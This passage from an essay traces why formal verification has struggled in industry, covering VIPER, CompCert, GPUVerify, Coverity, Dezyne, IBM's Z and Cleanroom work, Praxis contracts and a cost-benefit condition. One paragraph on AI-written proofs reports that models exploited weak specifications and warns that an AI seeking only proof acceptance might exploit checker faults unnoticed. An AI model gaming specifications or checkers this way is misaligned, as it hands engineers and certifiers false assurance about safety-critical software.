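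The episode did more harm to trust in the word "verified" than to the chip or to official support for formal methods. In May 1991 the ministry said that nobody had found an error in VIPER's design, though none of its own safety-critical systems used the chip (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie gives commercial reasons for the poor sales: customers preferred microprocessors whose bugs they already knew, and VIPER was too simple and slow for many uses. In April 1991, with the lawsuit under way, the ministry issued an interim standard, 00-55, which favoured formal proof for the most critical software. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on engineers elsewhere, but Charter and Teknis had paid for an incomplete proof, and other buyers had reason to be more suspicious afterwards.

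### Bugs in verified systems

VIPER had no known design faults, although its proof was unfinished. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported bugs in CompCert, the verified C compiler, despite its finished proof. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs, then compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If the compiled programs behaved differently, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in the compilers they tested.

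Some of CompCert's bugs were in the front end, which first processes the C program and was not fully verified at the time. Others came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one kind of instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions that don't exist. Csmith found no wrong translations in the verified middle of the compiler, where it found bugs in every other compiler. About six processor-years of testing also found no wrong translations anywhere in the version under development in early 2011. This is the kind of objective evidence that De Millo and colleagues had asked for, and it came from people who had not built CompCert.

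Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They tested and read the code of three research systems that spread data or computation over several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were where verified code met unverified code, such as the functions that handle files and network messages. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found no errors in the verified protocols, but some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong answers.

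These studies suggest that proofs remove bugs from the part they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the trusted base and the boundary with unverified code. For the tank, that means the code that converts the sensor's voltage into a level and the code that drives the valve.

### "Formally verified" in 2026

Nobody is going to read the roughly 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote in Anthropic's no-crash project, so the scene that De Millo and colleagues imagined is now real. This has reopened the question of what outsiders can conclude when a company calls its software "formally verified". Keles puts the worry bluntly in the title of an essay, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Donaldson gives in substance the same answer that Maurer gave in 1979, which is that the proof assistant checks the proof independently, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it.

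That answer is logically sound, but it makes a fault in the proof assistant more serious. A person who accidentally exploited such a fault would probably notice that the theorem was absurd. An AI system that makes a huge number of attempts, and whose only goal is to get a proof accepted, might find and use the fault without anyone noticing. Tan's models exploited weak specifications in much this way, though they did not exploit faults in the checker. In the 1980s, Cohn described a sensible precaution, proposed by Keith Hanna, of agreeing on a standard format for proofs so that a different program at another site can check them again.

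Most of the problems reported so far with AI-written verification, such as the mistakes in Succinct's trusted base, have been in what the theorems state or assume. Many of the older bugs were there too. People can read these parts, but it is a lot of work. At 50 lines a page, the trusted part of the Signal proof would fill more than 500 pages.

Short descriptions of such work leave out as much as VIPER's advertisements did. The headline "DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code" omits that the proof doesn't cover key generation or timing leaks. Cohn's rule would help, because an engineer learns very little from "Claude verified this library" and more from a statement that one compiled program, running on a simplified model of a RISC-V machine, exits normally for every input under 64 MB.

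An unread proof also doesn't help anyone understand why the system works. De Millo and colleagues quoted the mathematician Yuri Manin's view that a good proof "makes us wiser". The short proof for the tank with the slow valve does this by showing that the level is below 97 whenever the valve is open. An engineer who knows this and sees the valve open at 98 can tell at once that one of the proof's assumptions has failed, while there is still time to stop the pump. A proof of 600,000 lines may contain equally useful facts, but somebody has to find them and tell the people who run the plant.

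## Why research tools seldom become engineering tools

An engineer who wants a proof needs a tool that works on the project's own code. Most verification tools begin as prototypes for a research paper, and turning a prototype into a product takes years of work that earns researchers little credit. The tools that many engineers do use mostly provide much less than a proof that the whole system meets its specification.

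### From a small language to real code

Suppose a researcher invents a way to find invariants automatically, such as "the level is below 97" for the tank. The paper will probably define a small language with whole numbers, conditions and loops, show that the method is correct for that language, and report how a prototype did on some examples. Donaldson notes that researchers often define and evaluate formal methods in such simplified settings. This is a sensible way to explain an idea, since the details of a real language would obscure it.

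The tank's real controller is more likely to be in C. The threshold of 95 may be a macro, a name that the preprocessor replaces with its value before compilation. A few lines of assembly language may read the sensor, and a build system decides which files to compile for this site and with which settings. The prototype can't handle any of this until somebody writes a front end, the part of the tool that reads source code, and decides what each odd feature means for the proof. Shared frameworks such as Clang/LLVM now do much of the reading, but the tool's developers still have to make those decisions.

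University researchers have little reason to turn research tools into engineering tools. Donaldson writes that academic computer science undervalues tool-building, which makes it a risky career choice, and that many formal methods researchers don't want to do it or don't know how. Work such as adding support for macros doesn't supply the new idea that a paper needs.

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 300 papers about formal methods for railways. Only 32% of the studies involved an industrial partner, and 41% presented only examples. The paper also cites a survey of 44 people at a 2017 railway conference, half of them from industry. Many of the tools that academics were studying most actively, mainly model checkers, received few or no mentions from the industrial respondents.

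### Parnas's criticism and a reply

David Parnas, who had helped analyse the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power plant, thought that the methods themselves were also at fault. In *“Formal methods” technology transfer will fail* (1998), he argued that they had to become more practical and produce documents that are easier to read than the programs they describe. In *Really Rethinking 'Formal Methods'* (2010), he called on researchers to question the assumptions behind the best-known methods to see why so few people had adopted them, in effect accusing researchers of advocating their methods more than they investigated them.

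The 2010 article listed 17 things to rethink. One was that many methods didn't account for the finite limits of computers, which Parnas called "one of the most frequent causes of bugs". A proof about ordinary whole numbers doesn't apply to a counter that overflows at 32,767. Another was that researchers needed ways to derive the mathematical model from the program's text, because a model that a person writes separately may not match the code.

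*Did SPARK 2014 Rethink Formal Methods?* (2016) is a reply from AdaCore, which develops the annotation-based verifier SPARK. It says the article influenced SPARK's redesign, and it answers 13 of the 17 points. SPARK proves that numbers and array positions stay within their limits, and it derives its model from the program itself. The reply is weaker on timing. SPARK can check that an input has been zero for the past five seconds, but AdaCore leaves a program's running time to other kinds of analysis, even though a tank controller that gives the right answer after the next cycle has begun is still dangerous.

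AdaCore was assessing its own product, but its technical answers are specific enough to be credible. They show that a practical tool can meet most of Parnas's objections. However, AdaCore says earlier versions of SPARK already included some of these answers, and those versions had not made formal methods common by 2010. Better-designed methods were probably necessary, but they weren't enough.

### GPUVerify

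Donaldson's own team, with researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research, did build a tool for real code. GPUVerify, begun in 2011, checks kernels, which are programs that thousands of threads run at the same time on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel has a data race if two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The kernel's result may then depend on timing. The team set out to prove only that kernels have no data races or closely related faults, which is much easier than proving that they compute the right answer.

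Checking every order in which thousands of threads could run would take far too long. But in most kernels of the time, threads coordinated only at barriers, points where each thread waits for the others. Such a kernel gives the same result in any order as long as it has no races, so the tool can check a single order for races.

Thousands of threads are still too many to examine one by one, so GPUVerify uses a two-thread abstraction. A race always involves two threads, so the tool only has to show that an arbitrary pair can't race. It makes no assumptions about what the remaining threads have written to shared memory.

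For example, suppose 1,000 threads, numbered from 0 to 999, share the work on an array of a million numbers. Thread i handles positions i, i + 1,000, i + 2,000 and so on, which all leave the remainder i when divided by 1,000. Different threads have different remainders, so no two threads handle the same position. This short argument covers all 499,500 pairs of threads.

The argument depends on an invariant about remainders, which most GPU programmers would not know how to write. GPUVerify therefore generated many candidate invariants from patterns the team had seen in real kernels. It repeatedly discarded the candidates it couldn't prove until the remaining ones were enough to prove each other.

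The tool's guesses often worked without help from the user. When they failed, the tool reported a possible race that looked at first glance like a real one. Adding more guesses made the tool slower and its running time harder to predict. The solver was also unpredictable, and switching to a different one could change the running time dramatically.

The two-thread abstraction also caused false alarms. Suppose the threads fill a shared table with positions, and each thread then writes to the position it finds in its own entry. There is no race if all the positions are different. But GPUVerify doesn't track what other threads have written, so it can't rule out that two entries are the same. The team later let users supply such facts by hand, which made the tool less automatic.

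GPUVerify found several real races in public collections of kernels, and the Finnish company Rightware used it to check a set of benchmarks. Donaldson thinks it handled most real kernels and that the two-thread abstraction was a worthwhile trade-off. The main limitation was that the automated reasoning was unpredictable. Audiences kept asking whether the GPU's compiler could be trusted, which eventually led Donaldson to fuzzing.

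### Coverity and its customers' code

Academics founded Coverity in 2002 to sell their bug-finding tool. The company had fewer problems with reasoning because it never promised a proof. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team turned the research tool into a product. As researchers, they would invent checks, run them on a few million lines of code, usually Linux, count the bugs and write a paper. They expected selling the tool to require mostly attractive packaging.

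The first difficulty was finding the customer's code. Coverity's tool originally repeated the commands of make, a standard build program, substituting itself for the compiler. One potential customer had never heard of make. Another had to reinstall Linux after running the tool, because it had misread a folder name and caused a clean-up command in the customer's build to delete every file on the machine. Coverity then changed the tool to monitor everything the build did. Users could start it by typing one word before their build command, but the next large company had no build command and started its builds with a button on a screen.

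Coverity's tool had to read customers' code, which often broke the rules of the C standard. Bessey and colleagues write that "the C language does not exist", because programmers write whatever their own compiler accepts. One large networking company had a file that gave two inputs of a function the same name, which the standard forbids but the company's compiler allowed. Programmers of embedded systems used an @ sign to place a variable at a chosen memory address. Nonstandard code like this in a widely shared file could stop the tool from reading any of the customer's program, and the customer would blame the tool. Coverity assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full-time, but they never finished.

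Safety-critical customers made this harder. Changing a compiler often means paying for certification again, so some of them were using compilers that were decades old. Coverity sometimes had to buy copies of these compilers on eBay to find out what code they accepted.

Error messages mattered as much as the analysis. In a research group, a tool's users are usually the people who built it, but Coverity's users often knew little about how it worked and tended to label any message they didn't understand as a false alarm. The person who ran the tool might be a build engineer judged only on whether every program in the nightly build finished successfully. This engineer had no reason to correct code that the official compiler had accepted.

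By December 2009 about 700 customers had licensed Coverity, for a total of more than a billion lines of code. This success required giving up proof, so a clean report did not show that the code was free of errors. Coverity could skip any assembly code, or even a whole file, that caused trouble. A tool that offers a proof has to handle such code or state an assumption about it, which somebody then has to check.

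Facebook's Infer is a similar compromise. It grew out of a logic for proving programs correct, but programmers use it to find certain kinds of bug, such as memory errors, in code they are changing. Donaldson cites reports from Facebook and Google that emphasise fitting such tools into programmers' normal work.

### Tools that lose their support

Microsoft kept more of the original goal by narrowing the problem. Its Static Driver Verifier checked Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system use devices such as printers and disks. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier*, the tool examined all possible paths through a driver's code, using a model of the operating system and a set of rules. One rule required drivers to acquire and release locks in the correct order. The rules covered how a driver interacts with Windows, so a printer driver could follow all of them and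 still print the wrong page.

Microsoft also used to require results from the tool, a simpler analyser, or both before certifying drivers for the server version of Windows, an advantage that few research prototypes get. Donaldson lists the tool with seL4 and CompCert among the field's successes.

Microsoft has since retired Static Driver Verifier (SDV). The driver kit for Windows version 24H2 omits it, and certification now requires results from CodeQL, which searches code for patterns described in queries. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* gives practical reasons: a dedicated team at GitHub maintains CodeQL, developers can write their own queries, and it works on more kinds of driver project. Microsoft doesn't claim that SDV gave wrong answers, and it admits that CodeQL can't yet provide the same checks. The company chose broader coverage and easier maintenance over a more thorough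 analysis of each driver.

Smaller suppliers have the same problem with less money. Chiari and colleagues cite a report for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which found that several industrial formal methods tools, including Esterel Studio, had disappeared because their developers couldn't secure their maintenance, partly because the tools had so few users. This is a serious risk for a safety engineer because a plant may operate for decades, and without the tool nobody can easily recheck a proof after a change to the controller.

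### Dezyne

The Dutch company Verum avoided the problem of reading its customers' C code by generating the code itself. Engineers describe a component in Verum's own language, Dezyne, and the tool uses model checking to look for faults such as deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. It then translates the component into C or C++.

Chiari and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified cruise control. The driver can switch it on, set a speed, and suspend it by pressing a pedal. Dezyne verifies within seconds that the cruise control never keeps the throttle active after the driver presses a pedal. The software that reads the pedals can be ordinary C code, which Dezyne doesn't check. Dezyne relies instead on a description of how that code behaves, and the programmer is responsible for ensuring that the code matches it.

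To find out how Dezyne works in practice, Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven engineers from companies that use it, which include ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. Verum's management proposed 15 people at 15 companies, and the researchers selected those with at least three years of professional experience and six months with Dezyne. One of the researchers works for Verum.

The interviewees reported better code where software controls hardware, and less time spent looking for faults. Most changes to their work came at the design stage. All seven thought formal methods bring products to market sooner. Four said that Dezyne scales well, and users generally split components that were too large to verify. But they still considered better scalability one of the most urgent tasks for researchers, probably because splitting components takes time. All seven found it difficult to express complicated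 algorithms in the language.

These engineers had kept using the tool, and the researchers acknowledge that Verum's managers may have passed over less enthusiastic customers. Their complaints are therefore more convincing than their praise. Even in this group, five of the seven engineers thought it possible to assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods.

Dezyne also gives up generality, because it can't express timing, probabilities or numbers with a fractional part. For the tank, it could show that the controller always orders the valve to close when the level is too high, but not that the flow stops within two minutes.

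### When the tool itself is wrong

A safety project also needs evidence that the tool is reliable enough for the way the project uses it, which engineers call tool qualification. This matters most when the tool's result replaces another check, because a fault in the tool could then let a fault in the product go unnoticed. This work is slow and gives researchers little to publish, so a vendor or the project itself usually has to do it. Dezyne, for example, has no certification under the European railway standards, although Chiari and colleagues rate it as mature and widely used.

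The concern has some basis. Researchers tested the analysis tool Frama-C with Csmith, the program that had found bugs in C compilers, and Frama-C's developers fixed 50 bugs as a result. Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches its description in C. Companies approve designs based on these tools' results. Some of the tools wrongly rejected matching designs, and in some cases the researchers could use such a mistake to make the tool "prove" something false. The vendors have since fixed the bugs. Donaldson isn't fully convinced that bugs of this kind are very dangerous in practice, but a certifier can't assume they are harmless.

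### Cheaper tools and different incentives

AI coding agents have made the unglamorous parts of tool-building much easier. Donaldson's examples are making a front end handle the unusual features of a particular codebase, connecting a verifier to a different solver, and fitting it into a build system. A researcher's unwillingness to do such work is now, in Donaldson's words, a "rather weak" excuse. It is less clear whether AI will transform high-quality software that has to last for many years, and someone still has to maintain an agent-written prototype over that time.

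AI also makes it more practical to analyse compiled code instead of source code. Bessey and colleagues found Java easier to support than C because they could analyse the compiler's output, which is much more uniform. The 2026 proofs about Signal and the open-source libraries were also about machine code, so they didn't need a front end that could handle different dialects of C. In the past, such proofs would have been too long to be practical for programs of that size.

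At least one funder is changing the incentives. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026. ARIA is seeking three to six teams to build "production-grade, security-critical software components" with machine-checked proofs, with AI central to the work (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Each team gets about £2.5 to £3.5 million. Each eight-week cycle consists of six weeks of building, one week in which an independent team tries to break the result, and one week of review.

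ARIA's funding terms reward work towards deployment, which academic careers tend not to reward. ARIA assesses whether a team has a credible route to deployment, and calls adoption the programme's "ultimate test of success". If a team has taken no steps towards deployment within a year of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the software openly. The call excludes projects that would produce only tools, though another part of the programme pays for the underlying methods.

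One of the funded projects is Keystone, an effort by Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland to verify the software that runs large language models. Several customers may share one GPU, so a fault could expose one customer's data to another. The proof also has to cover the many speed optimisations in the real software.

People can adopt a verified component without learning formal methods. One of ARIA's examples is a server for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer, that could directly replace an existing one. Donaldson has seen something similar with SPIR-V, a standard language for GPU programs. Working with Google engineers, Donaldson's group wrote a small formal model of some confusing rules in the standard and compared it with the text, the official tests and the engineers' understanding. The standard now contains the group's simpler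 rules, so everyone who follows it benefits, whether or not they know about the model. This approach suits parts that many systems share, but helps less with a tank's control logic, which may be unique to one site.

There is little evidence yet that engineers are using the results of ARIA's call. Its first projects were due to start on 1 September 2026 and run until the end of November 2027, so by early December 2026 they would have completed only one eight-week cycle. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes plans for real-world adoption but lists no component in use. Because the call is about cybersecurity, even a complete success would not produce a qualified tool for safety engineers.

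## Trained people, management support and who pays

Even a good tool is of little use without engineers who can work with it, managers who give them time to learn, and someone willing to pay before there are results. IBM tried three ways of training its programmers in formal development in the 1970s and 1980s, with very different results. Its best-known formal development project, on the transaction-processing system CICS, won a Queen's Award in 1992, but the laboratory that had used the method kept hardly any of it.

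### Three ways to train a company

Around 1980, Cliff Jones and Derek Andrews taught a course for IBM's European laboratories on the Vienna Development Method (VDM), a notation and method for specifying programs and developing them in steps. Jones and Thomas compare how two of the laboratories used VDM.

At Böblingen in Germany, managers enrolled most of their active programmers, roughly one project group at a time. A group typically spent two weeks at a hotel in the Black Forest on lectures and exercises, then a third week starting a formal description of a simplified version of its own product. The programmers returned to work with that first draft and with colleagues who knew the same notation. The managers said they were too busy to take such a long course themselves, so the teachers had to prepare a shorter one for them.

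The laboratory at Hursley in England let individuals from any project sign up for training. When one of its projects later wanted to write formal specifications, it had no group of engineers who all knew VDM well enough.

Harlan Mills had started earlier, in the first half of the 1970s, in IBM's Federal Systems Division. The division's work included ground software for the Apollo flights, software for the Space Shuttle and an anti-missile system (Mills, 1980, *The management of software engineering*). Mills was the division's Director of Software Engineering and Technology, according to IEEE's *About Harlan D. Mills*, and he persuaded the head of the division to attend the first course. After that, no manager below the head could claim to be too busy. Engineers had to pass the course, and most of the division's developers took it.

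The division's programming standard also required programmers to note beside every loop why they believed it achieved its aim. The standard gave an example but prescribed no notation. For the tank controller, it would be enough to write that the level stays below 97 because the valve shuts at 95 and a cycle adds at most 2.

According to Jones and Thomas, the Böblingen courses led to several successes, including a published language for specifying and designing large systems. The scattered volunteers at Hursley had so little lasting effect that IBM had to train people there again, in a different notation.

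Mills's course had the most lasting influence. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed Richard Linger, who had developed the course with Mills, for *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993). The course grew into a textbook and then, in the early 1980s, into a method called Cleanroom. Cleanroom programmers argue in team reviews that each piece of code meets its specification, instead of testing it themselves. Testers then estimate the reliability of the whole program from realistic use. By 1992 IBM had a 15-person centre for spreading Cleanroom and had trained hundreds of employees. The centre lent experienced practitioners to new teams so that each laboratory could eventually manage by itself. Its managers named management commitment and team motivation as critical conditions for success.

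This favours Mills's approach of starting at the top, but the three cases are not a controlled comparison. The Federal Systems Division did very demanding projects for government customers, so its director had unusually good reasons to listen. Jones and Thomas base their account on Jones's memory of conversations with Mills, and Linger was promoting the method he described. Cleanroom was also easier for people to use than formal verification, because colleagues check the arguments instead of a machine. That may be partly why it lasted.

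### CICS

The Hursley project that needed trained people was CICS (Customer Information Control System). Banks, airlines and insurers used it at about 30,000 sites, and it earned IBM about $2.3 billion in 1989. By the early 1980s its code was full of patches going back to the late 1960s. Craigen and colleagues report that the development team, then about ten people, "did not know what CICS really was". The existing specification was written in pseudocode, an informal imitation of a programming language, and did not record the system's state or the conditions each operation relied on. Developers often could not find a mistake until somebody had written the code.

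The demand for something better therefore came from the developers. The link with Oxford was partly luck. According to Finney (1998), the CICS manager Tony Kenny met Tony Hoare, who led Oxford University's Programming Research Group, by chance in 1981. After months of discussion, the laboratory and the university signed a research contract, which they renewed repeatedly until 1993.

The Oxford group was developing the notation Z, which describes a system's state using sets and logic. A Z specification consists mainly of boxes called schemas, each specifying what is true before and after an operation. For the tank, one schema could specify that if the reading is 95 or more before the operation, the valve is shut after it. Small schemas combine into larger ones, which was one reason Hursley chose Z over IBM's own design language.

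IBM committed to Z at the end of 1983. The following year, by Finney's figures, about 130 people took courses in writing Z, 33 took courses in reading it, and 51 studied how to refine a specification into a design. The team then used Z to rewrite some of the system's basic services, including storage management. The resulting release, CICS/ESA 3.1, came out around 1990 with 268,000 lines of new or changed code. The Z specifications filled 2,000 pages and covered 37,000 of those lines fully and another 11,000 partly.

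The CICS developers attempted very little proof because they expected it to take too long. The project is therefore evidence about formal specification and about whether a company will keep using a mathematical method, but not about what proofs would have cost or found.

### What IBM measured

IBM counted problems per thousand lines of code at seven stages: three levels of design, three kinds of testing, and the first eight months of use by customers. The finding mentioned earlier, that the parts specified in Z had more problems found early and fewer found late, comes from these counts. This pattern would be expected if writing the specification forces people to face awkward cases early. Finney notes that researchers found a similar pattern in a later air traffic project. Hursley had also added an early design document to its standard process to accommodate the Z specifications, and teams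 came to write that document even for modules that didn't use Z.

IBM used its figures to claim that customers reported 2.5 times fewer problems in the code specified in Z, which is the same as the 60% reduction that Craigen and colleagues heard about in interviews. It also claimed that the total development cost of the release fell by 9%. In 1992, IBM and Oxford's computing laboratory jointly received the Queen's Award for Technological Achievement, and the citation stated that Z had "reduced development costs significantly".

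Finney found the published evidence for these claims weak. The graph of problems at each stage has no scale on its vertical axis. The papers don't make clear whether IBM compared the Z code only with the other new code or also with the 500,000 lines it had left unchanged. The team didn't choose the modules for Z at random, and the people who wrote them had help from Oxford's experts and probably closer supervision. Eight months was also a short time to count customers' problems, since many customers don't install a new release right away.

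IBM estimated the 9% cost saving from the programmer days saved on fixing problems, and Finney suspects that the estimate left out the extra time spent on writing specifications and on training. A rough calculation supports this suspicion. The 37,000 lines were 14% of the new and changed code. If cost was proportional to the number of lines, saving 9% of the cost of the whole release would mean developing those lines for about a third of their normal cost. That is hard to believe of a team's first serious attempt, unless the modules were far more difficult than the rest.

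Other assessments were more modest. Nix and Collins (1988), in *Use of software engineering, including the Z notation*, expected significantly fewer defects for "ultimately little additional development cost" rather than a saving. Craigen and colleagues judged that the cost of the process was about the same once training was considered, although nobody had collected figures for the training. The shift of faults to earlier stages is fairly credible, because it agrees with the developers' accounts and with the later project, but the saving is not established.

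### Why Z faded at Hursley

Craigen and colleagues found in 1992 that Z had not spread beyond the CICS group, apart from one very small project. At an informal reunion in September 2011, Hoare, Jones and two Oxford researchers from the CICS project, Ian Hayes and Ib Sørensen, found little trace of Z still in use at Hursley.

Jones and Steve King, another Oxford participant, say this happened because there were not quite enough supporters inside IBM, some of them moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers came to choose the methods for later releases. Managers' attitudes had always varied. One fairly senior manager replied "I hate mathematics" when Jones explained that Z was just mathematical notation.

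A lack of trained people can't have been the whole problem, because well over a hundred had taken the courses in 1984 and the main CICS group had about 400 members in 1992. The bigger shortage at Hursley was probably of people who would defend Z when somebody proposed dropping it. Standard Telephones and Cables, a British telecommunications company, had a similar experience. It trained more than 200 engineers in VDM within two or three years, with the group's technical director as sponsor. Then the management changed, and two leaders of the work left for the software company Praxis and took with them a European contract for a formal specification.

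A lack of tools is a less convincing explanation. Jones and Thomas mention that people at IBM wanted better tools for writing and maintaining Z documents and pressed for an official standard for the notation, which appeared only in 2002. But the developers told Craigen and colleagues in 1992 that they were happy with their tools. They had started with pencil and paper and built simple programs for printing, cross-referencing and checking as they needed them.

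IBM's library system may have mattered more, because it stored the code but not the Z documents. Developers were already finding it difficult to keep the specification in step with the program, and engineers who inherited an outdated specification would have had little reason to consult it. Nobody seems to have investigated whether this happened, however, and the explanation based on people also comes from participants' recollections many years later.

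The end of the Oxford contract would have made all of this worse, because much of the expertise had come from outside. Jones and Thomas think expertise is more stable inside the company that uses it. Praxis, which Thomas co-founded, had its founders' support and its own courses, and it kept using formal methods for decades. Jonathan Lawrence, who reviewed the CICS history for Jones and Thomas, drew a different lesson, that researchers should not be too ambitious. A company that adopts one useful habit, such as the note beside each loop, loses less when its enthusiasts leave.

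### What engineers need to know

At Praxis, a computer science graduate needed one day of training in discrete mathematics and four in the notation to read a formal specification and begin to understand it. Learning to write a good one took longer and required work on a real project with experienced people nearby. Jones and Thomas explain that a short course on a notation doesn't teach people to abstract, or decide what to leave out of a description. They think the most important difficulty in the early projects was probably the shortage of people with a broad grasp of the theory.

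They also believe things have improved. Peter O'Hearn, whose verification company Facebook bought in 2013, told Jones that engineers at Facebook had accepted the tools partly because basic ideas from computer science are now much more widely known.

ter Beek and colleagues, who include engineers from Amazon, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the railway company CLEARSY, are less satisfied. They write that too few graduates understand their responsibility to provide evidence that software meets its requirements, or that evidence from testing alone can never be strong enough. The skills they want from a formal methods course are abstraction and mathematical reasoning, and they report that industry representatives confirm the value of both. Those representatives had used formal methods in their own projects, so they can't speak for an average employer. Thomas is an author of both papers, and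 the two views are compatible if the large technology companies simply have more well-prepared applicants to choose from than a firm that makes valve controllers.

In the expert survey by Garavel and colleagues, 62% of respondents said that developers are reluctant to change how they work, nearly as many as cited a lack of training, so better teaching would not remove every obstacle.

AI assistance now lets people do useful work with much less training. Donaldson had never used Lean before proving a result in it about randomly generated data, and he made rapid progress on what became a sizeable proof. His twelve years in formal methods must have helped, so his experience is better evidence of how quickly a specialist can learn a new tool than of how a control engineer who has never seen a proof would do. Donaldson expects AI to produce many more people who know enough to be effective. He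 also expects fewer people with deep expertise, because "learning often comes from being lost for a while" and an engineer can always ask an AI model for help. He calls this a hunch.

For a safety team, the most useful training would then be in reading specifications and finding what they omit. Praxis's experience suggests that engineers can make a start on this in a week. A company might need only one or two people who can judge whether an AI system has proved the right thing. A manager could approve training for one or two people more easily than three weeks of training in the Black Forest for everybody, but the company would depend heavily on each of them, as Hursley did.

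### Early costs and late benefits

Formal specification moves work to the start of a project. Craigen and colleagues studied a 23-month Praxis project to build a set of software design tools. Praxis spent the first seven months on the requirements and the formal specification, and those two tasks took 36% of the recorded effort. Jones and Thomas observe that this is hard on managers who feel comfortable only when they can "weigh the code".

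A contract can make the early work worthwhile for the company that does it. In the early 1990s Praxis built CDIS, a system that displays information to air traffic controllers in London. Praxis wrote a formal specification while still bidding, and sent the customer, National Air Traffic Services (NATS), more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. Although the project cost more than Praxis's annual turnover, the company agreed to repair any major fault free for five years, because the specification defined exactly what it was promising. The system later failed so rarely that NATS had to ask for its staff to be retrained in restarting it.

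Praxis also gave free warranties on some other projects, if the client had agreed a formal specification. Both sides could then distinguish a fault, which Praxis would repair for free, from a new request, which the client would pay for. Such a warranty also gives the contractor a financial reason to avoid faults.

Good results didn't always lead to more orders. The US National Security Agency commissioned Praxis to build Tokeneer, an experimental system that controls entry to a secure room, to test whether formal methods were practical. The agency found no faults in the system and told Praxis that the team's productivity was the highest it had ever seen, but it didn't buy the tools or any further projects.

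The people who would pay for verification are often not the ones who would benefit. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of widely used open-source software, where the maintainers bear most of the cost while every user gains. No single user has a strong reason to pay for the others. The essay predicts that AI will only partly solve this, because someone still has to commission even a cheap proof. Its forecast that AI would speed up verification 3 to 10 times over the next few years now looks far too low, but the argument about who pays doesn't depend on it.

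### When verification pays

These considerations fit into one condition. Formal verification pays for someone if

S + P + nM < T + qL

where the letters have the following meanings:

- S is the cost of the specification;
- P is the cost of the first proof;
- n is the number of times the proof has to be redone after changes, and M is the cost each time;
- T is the cost of the testing that the proof replaces;
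- q is the reduction in the probability of an accident over the system's life;
- L is the loss that the payer would suffer in the accident.

The left side is the cost and the right side is the expected benefit. The figures in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of pounds. Let S = 0.5, P = 1.0, M = 0.2, n = 5, T = 0.8 and q = 0.02, as q would be if the proof lowered the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. The cost is 0.5 + 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.5.

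Suppose an accident would cost society as a whole 200. The benefit of verification to society is then 0.8 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.8, well above its cost. If the contractor who builds the controller would bear a tenth of the loss, or 20, and keep the whole saving on testing, the contractor's benefit is 0.8 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.2, less than half the cost. A contractor who considers only money will therefore decline the verification.

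If AI reduces P to 0.1 and M to 0.02, the cost falls to 0.5 + 0.1 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.7, and the verification pays for both.

| Invented figures, £ million | Cost | Benefit to society | Benefit to contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs by people | 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Proofs by AI | 0.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

With the cheaper proofs, the saving on testing alone (0.8) exceeds the cost, so the contractor gains even if we ignore accidents. But if the customer or the regulator still insists on all the tests, T is zero and the contractor's benefit is only 0.4, which doesn't cover even the reduced cost. The specification was a fifth of the cost before and is now more than two-thirds of it. Cheaper proofs can't bring the cost below 0.5, so any further large saving would have to come from the specification.

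A development manager whose budget ends at delivery pays for S and P, which total 1.5 without AI, but saves at most 0.8 on testing. Any accident that the proof prevents would have happened years later and been paid for from someone else's budget.

A contract can make verification worthwhile for the contractor when it is already worthwhile for society. With the original figures, verifying the controller leaves the contractor 1.3 worse off. If the customer bears the other nine-tenths of the loss, the verification is worth 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 to the customer. Any extra payment between 1.3 and 3.6 leaves both better off, which is a good reason for customers to require formal methods in new contracts, as some of Davis's interviewees suggested. Such an agreement is less likely if most of the loss would fall on neighbours or patients, because they take no part in the negotiations.

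### What the condition leaves out

Nobody knows q, the most important number, partly because a stuck gauge or a wrong requirement can cause an accident despite the proof. In the example, verification stops paying even for society if q is below 0.0085, and it would be hard to show that q is at least that high. Real figures are also scarce. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one full cost-benefit analysis of formal methods, which concerns railways.

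The condition also treats P as a known price, but proofs written by people were hard to schedule, and a late product can cost a company more than the proof. A company also has to pay for training on its first project, and it recovers that cost on later projects only if the trained people stay and their managers let them continue using formal verification.

The sum also leaves out some benefits. Hursley's developers reported better design reviews and fewer late faults from writing specifications without proofs. A company in the same position could compare S with that benefit and decide about P separately. Injuries and deaths are hard to translate into L, and a safety engineer may have a duty to prevent them even when the sum is negative. The operator might also reduce the risk more by spending the same money on a second, independent shut-off.

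Finally, a company may worry about setting a precedent. When NATS was considering iFACTS, a later system with code and proofs in SPARK, Thomas attended a meeting where someone objected to showing the proofs to the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, for fear that it would then always require such strong evidence. NATS ordered the system anyway, and the contractor delivered it using Z and SPARK.

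## Standards that required proof and standards that allow it

In April 1991, the British Ministry of Defence issued Defence Standard 00-55, which required its suppliers to use formal methods, including proofs, for safety-critical software in the equipment it bought. The ministry dropped the standard 14 years later. Civil standards for industrial plant, railways and aircraft recommend or allow proof but leave the choice to the developer.

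### How the ministry came to require formal methods

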